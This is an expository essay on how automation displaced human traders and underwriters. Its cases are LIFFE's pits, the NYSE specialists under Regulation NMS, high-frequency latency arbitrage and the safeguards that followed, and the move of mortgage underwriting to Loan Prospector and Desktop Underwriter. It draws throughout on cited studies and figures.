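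The revision weakens the case that a change in the rules decided the contest, but it doesn't settle the question. Cantillon and Yin acknowledge that the simulation leaves out how new members attract others by adding to trading volume. It also counts members, not how much they trade, and a few members can trade a great deal. American regulators had let DTB place terminals in the United States, and by October 1997 just ten American firms accounted for 18 percent of its Bund volume, according to Pirrong. Without that permission, some of those orders would still have reached Frankfurt, but probably not all.

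Competition over small differences in cost ended the Bund pit, but the same lower costs had failed to move the market between 1992 and 1996. DTB also needed owners willing to support it for years while it was the worse place to trade, and it probably got some help from regulators who let distant firms connect. It also needed LIFFE to wait nearly three months before answering the fee cut of January 1998.

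### The contracts that were supposed to need a floor

As LIFFE was losing Bund trading, it argued that the floor still suited its other main business, futures on short-term interest rates. In May 1998 a spokesperson told Verity that a computer could handle a simple contract like the Bund, but that no electronic system could yet replicate how the pit traded more complex ones. For example, a trader in short-term rates might want to buy the contract for one date and sell the contract for another in a single deal, to avoid completing only one of the two trades. LIFFE's trading in these products was up 58 percent that year, which seemed to support its argument. Sarkar and Tozzi, who had no stake in the matter, had also predicted in January that screens would not soon replace floor traders for large and complex trades.

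In June 1998, LIFFE's members voted 98 percent in favour of changes that included electronic trading. A new chairman, Brian Williamson, announced that the exchange would cut 60 percent of its 1,000 staff, and he sped up work on an electronic system called LIFFE Connect.

The floor had one more success first. When the euro arrived in January 1999, exchanges competed for futures on Euribor, its benchmark short-term interest rate. By April, LIFFE had nearly 90 percent of that trading (Garfield, 1999, *The bright side of Liffe*), although it still traded the contract mainly in a pit and Eurex was fully electronic. LIFFE already led in short-term rates, and traders stayed because other traders were there. The same preference for an active market had just drawn Bund trading away from the floor.

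It could not protect the floor from LIFFE's own electronic trading system. In September 1999 the exchange began running pit and electronic trading side by side for the same short-term contracts. Electronic trading accounted for 22 percent of Euribor volume in the first week and soon more than 30 percent, according to Mondo Visione. By late October, LIFFE (1999) reported, more than half of its business in these futures was electronic. The exchange had planned several months of parallel trading, but now announced that the pits for these contracts would close on November 19.

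This trial is cleaner evidence than the Bund contest because the exchange and the contracts were the same and customers could choose either method. The claim that complex trades needed people was plausible at first but wrong about eighteen months later, because the software had changed. The trial ended early, though, so nobody learned whether some trades would have stayed in the pit. Large customers had asked for a single system so that trading would not be split, and floor traders protested that LIFFE was rushing to save money before the electronic market had been shown to work, as The Independent's *Outcry among Liffe traders as Stir pits close* reported.

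Many floor traders had few skills they could use off the floor. One LIFFE insider told Hulse that most didn't really know what they were trading: "They could be trading sausages." Some left the business, and others retrained to trade on screens, where they needed to know more about why prices moved. The last pits, for commodities, closed on November 24, 2000.

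## The New York Stock Exchange: decimal prices, Regulation NMS and the end of the specialists

The rules in the Bund contest were fairly neutral between people and computers. In New York, the SEC changed the terms of competition twice in five years, first by making share prices move in cents and then by withdrawing protection from quotes that only a person could act on. Neither change required the New York Stock Exchange to automate, but the rules strongly influenced when it replaced its specialists, which it did in 2008.

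### Prices in cents

American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar until 1997 and then in sixteenths. In 2000 the SEC ordered the markets to convert to decimal prices, and by April 2001 shares traded in steps of one cent.

A specialist who bought 1,000 shares from one customer and sold them to another a minute later made $62.50 if the bid-ask spread was one sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. At a spread of one cent, the specialist made only $10, and had to buy and sell 6,250 shares to make $62.50. The narrower spread also gave less protection against price changes. If the price fell by a cent before the second trade, the specialist still made $52.50 at the wider spread but nothing at the narrower one.

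Many specialists lost less than this, because a thinly traded stock with a ten-cent spread didn't suddenly trade at a one-cent spread. The smaller price step also made it less expensive for specialists to trade ahead of customers, which they could do only by offering a better price. If a customer was waiting to buy 1,000 shares at $20.00, a specialist who wanted to buy first had to bid $20.0625 under the old system, at an extra cost of $62.50. With prices in cents, a bid of $20.01 was enough, at an extra cost of $10. So specialists earned less per share but could trade ahead of customers more often, and the arithmetic alone can't show whether their total income rose or fell.

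Customers with waiting orders had reason to resent this. Trust in the specialists suffered further in 2004, when five specialist firms paid about $242 million to settle charges that they had illegally put their own trades ahead of customers' orders.

Prices in cents also made large orders harder to fill all at once. An investor who wanted 50,000 shares might find a few hundred at the best price and the rest spread over the next several cents. A floor broker could stand at the post and buy a little at a time through the day, but a computer program could do much the same more cheaply. Large brokerages began offering such programs to their clients.

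### The floor was shrinking before Regulation NMS

Hendershott and Moulton used the exchange's records to measure the share of its trading in which a floor broker or specialist was the buyer or seller. They cite estimates from earlier studies of 70 percent in 1990–91 and 55 percent in 1997. The share was still above half at the start of 1999, but fell to slightly over 20 percent by June 2006 and under 10 percent by the middle of 2007.

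The decline became noticeable in 2002, around the time the exchange introduced OpenBook, a data feed that let investors elsewhere see the limit orders waiting in each stock. In 2003 the exchange also automated the posting of its best prices, which specialists had previously updated by hand. It introduced this change a few stocks at a time, which made the effect easier to isolate. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* finds that the change increased computer trading and that spreads in large stocks narrowed.

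People still completed most trades, however. The exchange had offered automatic execution since 2000, but only for limit orders of up to 1,099 shares, and investors had to wait 30 seconds between uses.

Investors were therefore giving up the services of floor brokers and specialists while the old rules still protected the floor's quotes, which is good evidence that competition mattered. But they still sent most of their orders to the exchange, which executed 79.1 percent of the volume in its listed stocks in January 2005 (SEC 2010).

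### Which quotes other markets had to respect

Suppose a specialist in New York offered shares at $20.00 while the best offer on an electronic market was $20.01. Under the old trade-through rule, an electronic market that received a customer's buy order had to match New York's price or send the order there and wait for a person to answer, by which time both prices might have changed. The electronic market's speed was therefore of little use whenever New York showed the better price.

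Rule 611, the new trade-through rule in Regulation NMS, protects only each exchange's best bid and best offer, and only if a computer can trade immediately against all the displayed shares. An electronic market could now sell at $20.01 and ignore a manual offer at $20.00. If the New York Stock Exchange had stayed manual, it would still have had to respect automated quotes elsewhere, while other exchanges could have ignored its own.

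Hendershott and Moulton conclude that the rule "effectively precludes traditional floor trading because human interaction is too slow." That goes further than the rule did, since a broker could still choose to send an order to New York for the better price, and the duty of best execution might sometimes have required it. The SEC (2010) more cautiously called Regulation NMS "an important impetus" for the exchange's decision to automate. It added that nearly everyone who commented on the rule thought the protection of manual quotes was seriously out of date.

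### The Hybrid Market

The exchange called its new system the Hybrid Market, and gave three reasons for it:

- Customers wanted a choice between the auction, which might find them a better price, and faster electronic trading.
- Trading volume would keep growing, and a more automated system could handle it more efficiently.
- Rule 611 would protect the exchange's quotes only if it offered automatic execution.

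Two of these reasons would have applied without Regulation NMS. Timing does little to show which mattered most, because the exchange filed its first plans for wider automatic execution in 2004, the year the SEC proposed Rule 611. But the exchange did follow the regulator's schedule. It finished adding the order types and other changes that Regulation NMS called for on February 28, 2007, just before markets had to start complying with Rule 611 in March.

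The main change reached stocks in batches between October 6, 2006 and January 24, 2007. The exchange raised the limit on automatic execution from 1,099 shares to one million and ended the 30-second wait. Market orders now qualified, as limit orders already did. A large order could take all the shares at the best price and continue to the next price. Most importantly, automatic execution became the default, where previously customers had to request it with a special code.

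Specialists and floor brokers could still take part, but mostly electronically. Brokers could place visible or hidden orders in the electronic order book, and specialists could run their own trading algorithms under rules meant to match what they had been allowed to do by hand. Specialists still ran the opening and closing auctions manually.

The exchange also kept people for emergencies. If a stock's price moved too far too quickly, automatic execution stopped and the specialist ran an auction, which was supposed to catch mistaken trades and calm the price. This fits the view that people move to the cases machines handle badly, but there were few such cases. At first, automatic execution was available 98.9 percent of the time, so the specialist was in charge of each stock for an average of about four minutes in a six-and-a-half-hour day. In February 2007 the exchange loosened the limits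 on price moves to make these interruptions even rarer.

### Faster trades at slightly worse prices

Because stocks switched on different dates, Hendershott and Moulton could measure Hybrid's effect. They picked 500 New York stocks at random, 50 from each tenth of the list ranked by company size, and matched each with a stock of similar size and share price on Nasdaq, which had not made the same change. If trading costs rose in the New York stocks compared with their Nasdaq matches, Hybrid was the likely cause.

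They compared the 20 trading days before each stock's switch with the 20 days after it. The floor's share of volume fell from 15.3 to 11.2 percent. Trading costs rose for all but the smallest fifth of companies, where there was no clear change. Relative to the Nasdaq stocks, the cost of buying shares and selling them again rose by nearly 10 percent. The increase was 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 53 cents on $10,000 of shares. For the largest companies, the cost rose by about 16 percent, though from a lower starting point.

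The difference persisted when the comparison covered a full year. New York spreads fell over that year, but by less than spreads in the matching Nasdaq stocks, so a before-and-after comparison of New York spreads alone would not have shown the effect.

In the final version of the study, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, Hendershott and Moulton (2011) report that the time to execute a market order fell from 10 seconds to less than one. They attribute the wider spreads to adverse selection. A specialist who handled an order manually had a moment to consider who might be behind it. With automatic execution, a well-informed trader could buy at the posted price before anyone could react.

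In their 2007 draft, they also found that before Hybrid, trades between people on the floor moved prices less than trades between electronic orders, as we would expect if people who dealt with each other every day avoided exploiting one another. After Hybrid, trades on the floor moved prices more, which they interpreted as a breakdown in cooperation.

The draft then attributes the higher costs to the decline in floor trading itself, which is harder to establish. Its method assumes that Hybrid affected costs only by reducing floor activity. But Hybrid also made trading faster, which could have widened spreads even if every floor trader had stayed, because dealers had less time to withdraw outdated prices. It is safer to conclude that the changes together made trading slightly more expensive.

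The 2011 version also finds that prices became more efficient, meaning they contained less short-term noise. The 2007 draft tested for a change in efficiency and found none, so this benefit is less certain than the wider spreads, which appear in both versions.

A small investor who didn't mind waiting ten seconds was probably a little worse off. But a fund whose program split one large order into hundreds of pieces, or traded many stocks at once, could gain more from speed than it lost on the spread. Hendershott and Moulton also cite evidence that markets attract more orders when their reported speed improves. As in the Bund pit, people lost work to a faster system even though the old one had offered customers something valuable.

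### What happened to the exchange after it automated

The SEC's 2010 review of the stock market compared trading in New York-listed stocks before and after these changes.

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange's share of volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Exchange's average time to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
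| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

Much of the fall from 79.1 to 25.1 percent came after January 2007, when the exchange already executed most orders automatically. It was then losing business as one automated market among several, so the fall alone does not show that customers rejected human trading.

The exchange also handled almost as many shares as before, about 1.7 billion a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009. These are rough estimates, made by multiplying its market share in each year by the daily volume, and they combine single months with longer averages. But they suggest that most of the lost market share reflects growth in trading elsewhere. Some of that trading went to a sister company, NYSE Arca, the electronic exchange that the New York exchange had acquired with Archipelago. In September 2009,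 NYSE Arca handled 13.2 percent of all US share volume, compared with 14.7 percent for the New York exchange.

The exchange's history may still have hurt it. Some rivals advertised response times of under a thousandth of a second, and a market designed around a trading floor had trouble matching them as exchanges went on to compete on speed. Rule 611 probably helped the rivals too. Because brokers had to respect the best automated quote on every exchange, even a small new exchange could attract orders by posting a better price.

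### From specialists to designated market makers

In October 2008 the SEC approved the exchange's request to replace specialists with designated market makers. Specialists saw incoming orders before anyone else, but had to let customers trade first at the same price. Designated market makers did not see orders early, and in return could share trades with customers at the same price. They also had to quote the best price in the market for a set part of each day, which software can do more easily than a person.

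Banks, and then electronic trading companies, took over most of the specialist firms. LaBranche, one of the largest, sold its New York market-making business to Barclays for $25 million in 2010, and Barclays sold its own market-making business there to the electronic trading firm GTS in 2016. Getco, a high-frequency trading firm, took over Bank of America's market-making business, and the Dutch trading firm IMC bought Goldman Sachs's.

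Floor staff did less well than the firms that took over the specialist role. Hendershott and Moulton note that brokerages cut their floor traders as the exchange introduced Hybrid, and that the exchange closed parts of the trading floor in 2007. By 2015, when Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg published *The New Stock Market*, a company's stock could trade on up to sixty competing venues and the specialists were gone.

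### The proposal to repeal Rule 611

The trade-through rule outlasted the specialists but may not last much longer. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) would repeal it and end a related restriction on posting a bid that equals or exceeds another market's offer.

The SEC argues that Rule 611 helped create too many exchanges. Eight exchanges and Nasdaq traded US stocks in 2005. By June 2026 there were 17 exchanges, and brokers had to take account of the protected quotes on all of them. Three more had been approved but had not yet opened. The rule was also supposed to encourage investors to display their orders publicly, but the share of trading in New York-listed stocks that took place away from public exchanges and other displayed markets rose from 13 percent in February 2005 to 47 percent in January 2026. The SEC also thinks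 that fast connections between markets and the duty of best execution have made the rule unnecessary.

Many people in the industry at least agree on the problem. *SEC’s Bid to End Order Protection Rule Stirs Industry Debate* (Schmerken, 2026) reports that many comment letters blamed the rule for scattering trading across too many venues. The American Securities Association's *ASA Submits Comments on SEC Proposal to Rescind Rule 611* supports repeal but recommends changes to the final version.

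Citadel Securities, a large electronic market maker, asked the SEC to reconsider. It would prefer a rule that protects quotes only on exchanges that handle a minimum amount of trading, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*. The trade association SIFMA (2026) wants the SEC to preserve the quality of the national best bid and offer, the benchmark brokers use to judge whether customers got a good price. Another concern, according to a summary of the debate by the law firm Parker Poe (2026), is that investors may display fewer orders if other markets can ignore them, which could widen spreads.

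The SEC received about 1,200 comments. Its director of trading and markets, Jamie Selway, said on October 20 that a decision was likely in the first quarter of 2027, and that he expected recommendations on exchange fees and minimum price steps at the same time (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). If these change together, it will be hard to tell which caused any later shift in trading.

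### Would the specialists have lost anyway?

A comparison with Nasdaq stocks gives a partial answer. The old trade-through rule covered stocks listed on exchanges such as New York's, but not stocks listed on Nasdaq. Traders in both had access to the same technology. The SEC (2010) says Nasdaq stocks had by then traded in a highly automated way, on many competing markets, for more than a decade. New York stocks began to switch only in October 2006. We would expect this pattern if the old rule had been holding back electronic competitors in New York.

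The comparison is imperfect because regulators had also helped electronic networks win Nasdaq's customers. In 1996 the SEC required Nasdaq dealers to display customers' orders that offered better prices than their own, and it took action against dealers for anti-competitive behavior. New York also started from a stronger position than the Nasdaq dealers, because it gathered most orders for a stock in one place and its specialists often found customers a better price. Investors might have stayed for those reasons even without the old rule.

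Of the four ways people can lose a decision to machines, the end of a protective rule best fits what happened at the exchange, though a new rule that favored machines also contributed. A legal requirement to automate is the easiest to rule out. The exchange automated while it still had most of its customers, so it acted at least partly because it expected to lose business.

Competition probably would have ended manual trading eventually. The floor's share of the exchange's volume had fallen by more than half between 1999 and mid-2006, before the new rule took effect, and large investors increasingly used programs that benefited from faster execution. But it is uncertain how long the specialists could have kept handling other people's orders under the old rule, since they had already survived for years alongside faster electronic markets.

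## High-frequency trading and why slow quotes lose money

The New York specialists lost customers because they handled orders slowly. Slowness can also lose a trader money directly, because anyone who posts a price has promised to trade at it until they withdraw it. When news changes what a share is worth, other traders can profit by accepting the old price before the trader who posted it reacts. A firm that relies on a person to update its quotes therefore risks trading losses on top of paying a salary.

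### How a quote goes stale

Suppose a share is worth $20.05, and a market maker bids $20.04 and offers $20.06. Whether a customer buys or sells, the market maker earns one cent a share.

Then futures on the whole stock market jump in Chicago, and the share is now worth $20.14. The market maker tries to cancel the offer at $20.06 while other traders try to buy at that price. If one of them buys first, the market maker loses eight cents a share, as much as it earns on eight ordinary trades of the same size. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. The sniper needs no secret information, because everyone can see the futures price.

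Say a person needs one second to notice the jump and cancel, an ordinary program needs 20 thousandths of a second, and a high-frequency firm needs 30 millionths. The last figure is realistic, since *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports a fastest observed reaction of 29 millionths of a second on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. In 2007 and 2008, the fastest traders on Nasdaq still needed two or three thousandths, according to *Low-latency trading* (Hasbrouck and Saar, 2013).

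The ordinary program is 50 times as fast as the person, but both lose the same eight cents to the high-frequency firm. The loss depends on whether anyone else is faster, so a person could make a living from quoting when the other traders were people too.

### Why charging more doesn't save the slow trader for long

A slow market maker can try to cover these losses with a wider spread. Suppose the share price jumps by nine cents once for every two ordinary customers, and each trade is for the same number of shares. A market maker who never cancels in time breaks even by bidding $20.02 and offering $20.08. They earn three cents a share from each of the two customers and lose six cents a share on the jump, which is the nine-cent move minus the three cents between their quote and the old price.

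Now suppose a faster rival arrives that cancels its quotes in time on three jumps out of four. It breaks even by bidding $20.04 and offering $20.06, since it earns two cents in total from the two customers and loses eight cents on only one jump in four. The customers go to the rival, but a sniper will still take the slow offer at $20.08 when the share jumps to $20.14. The slow market maker now trades only when it loses money, so paying the person less wouldn't help.

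Market makers at a disadvantage may not try to charge more. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026) models market makers as learning programs, one of which becomes better at predicting the next price move. When they compete closely for the same trades, the others narrow their spreads to match the better-informed rival and absorb the losses, although standard theory implies that they should widen their spreads to protect themselves. The advantage in this model is better information, not speed, but it puts similar pressure on the weaker firms.

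### A race that faster machines don't end

The problem remains even if computers replace every person. In a 2015 model by Budish, Cramton and Shim, several equally fast firms see the same news at the same moment. The exchange handles their messages one at a time, so one has to come first, even if only by a billionth of a second. If every firm becomes ten times faster, one still wins, and the prize is the same size because it depends on how often and how far prices jump. Each firm therefore keeps spending to get slightly ahead of the others, and investors pay for the race through wider spreads.

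Competition among the fast firms doesn't remove this cost. Using the earlier numbers, suppose there are four of them, and one quotes three cents either side of the share's value. For each jump, it earns six cents from customers. It cancels in time on one jump in four and loses six cents on each of the other three, an average loss of 4.5 cents per jump, which leaves a profit of 1.5 cents. Each of the other firms wins one race in four and gains six cents when it does, so it also averages 1.5 cents per jump. A firm that cut its spread would therefore earn less from quoting than it could from sniping.

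Being slow doesn't always drive a firm out of quoting. Aquilina and colleagues show that slow firms can also do the quoting in this model, at the same spread, while all the fast firms snipe. The slow firms then keep their customers but make no profit. In the London data, firms outside the six that won the most races posted about 58 percent of the quotes that traders hit in races, although many of these firms were probably using programs that were only a little slower.

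Ordinary market data record trades but not failed attempts, so they can't show who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the London exchange for the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to act on the same quote, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the messages arrived too close together for the second trader to be responding to the first.

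In the study, an average share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. The first message to arrive lost in about 4 percent of races because the exchange's own equipment added random delays.

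The average race was worth only about £2. The cost came to roughly half a basis point when spread over all trading outside the races, or about $5 on a $100,000 trade. An ordinary saver would hardly notice that, but a large fund might. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent, and that the prizes total around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks in London.

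Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then fills them together at one price. If the interval were a tenth of a second, a lead of five millionths of a second would matter only when news arrived in the last five millionths, about one time in 20,000. Snipers after the same stale offer would have to outbid one another, which would push the price toward the share's new value. In the original 2015 analysis, slow firms post quotes only under this design. Part of the penalty for being slow therefore comes from how exchanges process orders, and a different rule could reduce it.

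Exchanges have little reason to adopt such a rule themselves. Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (2019) that competition has driven down trading fees, but that exchanges still profit from selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own, both of which would be less valuable if the race ended.

### What customers gained from automated quotes

The best evidence that computers helped customers comes from the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automated quotes in 2003. Clerks at the specialists' posts had been typing in new prices and could barely keep up. Once software updated the quotes, trading programs elsewhere could see and respond to current prices.

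The exchange switched six large stocks on January 29, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on May 27. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used these dates to compare stocks that had switched with those that had not yet, in a sample of 1,082.

In the 2007 draft of the study, electronic messages rose by about 50 percent in the most active stocks, and spreads narrowed for the largest two-fifths of companies. Smaller companies showed no clear effect, possibly because most of them switched on the last date, leaving little to compare. Spreads narrowed because losses to better-informed traders fell. For the largest companies, a typical increase in computer trading reduced these losses by about 1.2 basis points, when the total cost of a trade averaged about 3.6 basis points. The abstract of the published version, by Hendershott and colleagues, also reports narrower spreads and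 less adverse selection.

Customers did not get all of the benefit. The draft finds that traders who posted quotes earned more after the change, perhaps because few firms had good programs at first. Specialists took part in a smaller share of trading in the largest stocks.

These results differ from the higher trading costs that followed the Hybrid Market because automated quotes and Hybrid helped different traders. Automated quotes gave the people and programs posting prices fresher information, so they could withdraw stale prices more easily. Hybrid helped the traders who were trying to trade at those stale prices.

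Later evidence also points to benefits from high-speed electronic trading. Hasbrouck and Saar studied several hundred Nasdaq stocks in October 2007 and June 2008. When high-speed activity was higher, spreads were narrower, more shares were on offer and short-term price swings were smaller. This held even in June 2008, when the Nasdaq index fell 8 percent. Aquilina and colleagues, who are critical of the speed race, accept that electronic trading has lowered trading costs overall, mostly in its early years. A firm that returned to manual quotes would have to ask its customers to give up those savings.

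### Programs that learn to charge too much

Most of the gain to customers depends on machines competing with one another on price. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) tested whether programs that learn from experience would compete this way. Each program tried different prices, kept a running estimate of the profit from each, and increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. The programs learned to protect themselves against better-informed traders, but still charged more than the competitive price, at which a market maker just breaks even.

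HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), the researchers' summary of the published study, reports that trading programs' quotes were sometimes almost twice the competitive level after about a million simulated trades. This can happen without collusion, because a program may undercut its rivals, happen to lose money on the next few trades, and wrongly learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Smaller price steps can make this worse, because the programs have more prices to test and learn less about each one. Adding more programs brings prices closer to the competitive level.

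These are simulations, and the result depends on how the programs learn. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (2026) proves that a different class of learning rules leads to average prices close to the competitive ones. A program that follows these rules ends up in a position where, in hindsight, it would have gained little by replacing one of its usual prices with another. The paper also warns against treating a widening of spreads by all market makers as collusion, since each will widen its spread independently when prices become more volatile.

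Even if machines competed only weakly with each other, human traders might still be unable to return. In the earlier example, the fast rival needed one cent on either side of the share's value, and the slow market maker needed three. The rival could charge two cents, double what it needed, and still charge less than the slow market maker.

### Safeguards after the flash crash and Knight Capital

In the flash crash of May 2010, the main US share indexes fell more than 5 percent in five minutes. SEC chair Schapiro told Congress in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* (2010) that 326 securities had fallen by more than 60 percent. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, some at a penny a share or less.

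Regulators responded with automatic limits rather than requiring a person to approve large or unusual trades. Within about six weeks, exchanges began halting trading in a large company's stock if its price moved 10 percent in five minutes. The SEC also approved a ban on "stub quotes", which were placeholder prices, such as a bid of one penny, that market makers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Many of the cancelled trades had taken place at those prices.

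In 2012 the SEC approved another system, called limit up/limit down, that blocks trades outside a moving price band. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. People can use the pause to check for news and change their orders, but then automatic trading resumes. Schapiro had told Congress in 2010, "We should not attempt to turn the clock back" to trading crowds on exchange floors.

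The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that check orders before they reach the market, including orders from customers who connect directly to an exchange. For example, a program can reject an order that would take a customer over its credit limit.

Those controls were inadequate at Knight Capital, a large market-making firm that lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

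Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the market access rule. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking automatic controls that would have stopped the orders, and for relying on staff to monitor a screen that did not alert them to the firm's growing exposure.

The rule keeps people responsible for the system. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply, and staff must design, test and review them. But software checks the individual orders, because a firm that waited even a second for a person's approval would leave its old quotes open to snipers. Since every broker must have these controls, none can gain an advantage by going without them.

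## Mortgage underwriting: competition among lenders and the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A mortgage lender has less reason to hurry than a stock trader. A family buying a house can wait several days for an answer, and nobody can profit from the lender's offer while an underwriter decides. Even so, lenders handed most underwriting decisions to software within about seven years, and no regulator told them to. Much of the pressure came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were the dominant buyers of ordinary mortgages from lenders and also supplied the software. Both were shareholder-owned companies with government charters (the government took control of them in 2008), so their standards worked partly like a big customer's demands and partly like regulation.

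### Why lenders follow the buyers' standards

Many mortgage lenders aren't banks and have no deposits to lend. They borrow on short-term credit lines and repay the money when they sell the mortgages, as Rahman (2024) explains in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*. Suppose such a lender has a $10 million credit line and makes 50 loans of $200,000. It can't make another until it sells one. If an underwriter approves a loan that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac won't buy, then even if the underwriter is right about the borrower, the lender has to find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price, or leave $200,000 of its credit line tied up.

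Lenders that kept their loans often followed the same guidelines, because the whole industry treated them as the benchmark. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) report that the eligibility rules of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and federal loan programs still often set the upper limit on the risk lenders will take.

### Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter

In 1995, Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter. A lender entered the borrower's income, debts and savings, along with details of the loan and the house. The software combined these with the borrower's credit record and returned a recommendation within minutes.

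If Loan Prospector rated a loan "accept", Freddie Mac would buy it without further analysis. If the rating was "caution", or "refer" for government-backed loans, a human underwriter had to examine the file and could still approve it. So the software could approve a loan without an underwriter, but only a person could make the final decision to reject one.

Freddie Mac built Loan Prospector on statistics about which past borrowers had defaulted, while early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter mostly put its existing manual guidelines into code. Fannie Mae switched to rules much like Freddie Mac's around 1997, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2025).

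Freddie Mac kept Loan Prospector's formula secret, but a one-page scorecard that it gave to underwriters shows how statistical rules differ from the old ones. The scorecard added points for risks and subtracted them for strengths, and a loan passed with 15 points or fewer. Foote and colleagues use it to score some invented applications, including these two, each with a 10 percent down payment:

| | First borrower | Second borrower |
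|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | over 50.5% (+30) | under 32.6% (0) |
| Credit score | over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) |
| Total | 14, passes | 17, fails |

The old rule that capped debt payments at 36 percent of income would have stopped the first borrower and let the second through.

### Underwriters against the software

In 1995 Freddie Mac bought nearly 1,000 mortgages from one large lender under a program for lower-income borrowers. The lender's underwriters had approved all of them. Freddie Mac's quality checks then suggested that many were too risky, so underwriters reviewed every file again, which took six months.

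Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) ran the same loans through reconstructed versions of Loan Prospector. They compared the underwriters' and the software's assessments with the borrowers' payment records up to mid-2001. The table shows their results as reprinted in *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), but combines some of the groups. A late-payment rate of 1 means that a group's borrowers fell 90 days behind as often as borrowers in the whole sample.

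| Verdict | Share of loans | Late-payment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters: accept | 52% | 1.04 |
| Underwriters: caution | 48% | 0.96 |
| 1995 software: accept | 45% | 0.21 |
| 1995 software: caution | 55% | 1.6 |
| 2000 software: accept | 87% | 0.70 |
| 2000 software: caution | 13% | 3.1 |

The loans that the underwriters accepted turned out no better than the ones they marked as risky. Their opinion also added nothing to the software's. Among loans that the 1995 version of the software accepted, borrowers fell behind equally often whether or not the underwriters had approved the loan. Among loans it marked "caution", the ones the underwriters liked did slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. Sending the difficult files to these underwriters would not have helped, which is some evidence against the view that people keep the cases machines handle badly.

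The test was hard for the underwriters partly because others had already removed the applicants they considered worst, so the reviewers had to find differences among loans that had all passed a human check. But the software found differences among the same loans. The results for the 1995 version are more convincing because Freddie Mac built it before most of these borrowers had much time to fall behind. By 2000, Freddie Mac had several more years of payment records to draw on.

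Freddie Mac also had a stake in the result. Gates and Zorn worked there, and the study used the company's data and system. When the study appeared, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants* suggested that it could affect new class-action lawsuits against both companies.

Approval rates rose as Freddie Mac revised the software. Gates and colleagues ran applications from 2002 through the 1995 and 2002 versions. The approval rate rose from 52 percent with the older version to 83 percent with the newer one for low- and moderate-income households, and from 70 to 90 percent for other households. The researchers attribute the increase to better predictions, but Freddie Mac was also taking more risk. In the earlier test, borrowers accepted by the 2000 version fell behind on their payments more than three times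 as often as those accepted by the 1995 version.

Automation can make approval harder. Collins, Harvey and Nigro (2002), in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, found that one bank would have rejected more low- and moderate-income applicants by strictly following its own scoring model than by using a simple system based on judgment.

### Why lenders switched

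Adoption was slow at first. In the first half of 1997, lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system. By 2000, the systems had processed 56 percent of the loans each company bought. *Automated Underwriting*, a 2006 Credit Slips blog post, puts automated underwriting at about two thirds of all home mortgages by 2002, including loans that lenders processed with their own software. In 2023, Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems alone handled around two thirds.

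Cost helps explain the slow start. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and lenders also had to train staff and connect the system to their other software. One lender told a trade magazine, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." Later estimates were more favorable, but they came from the companies promoting the systems. Freddie Mac claimed savings of $300 to $650 a loan, according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) reported a Fannie Mae study that estimated savings of about $1,300 a loan for lenders that used the software while the customer was applying.

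Use of underwriting software jumped in 1998, when many homeowners refinanced, replacing their mortgages with cheaper ones. Lenders that relied on people had to either keep customers waiting or quickly hire underwriters they wouldn't need after the rush. Software let lenders handle the extra applications without hiring many people. Average savings per loan understate this benefit, because it matters most in the busiest months.

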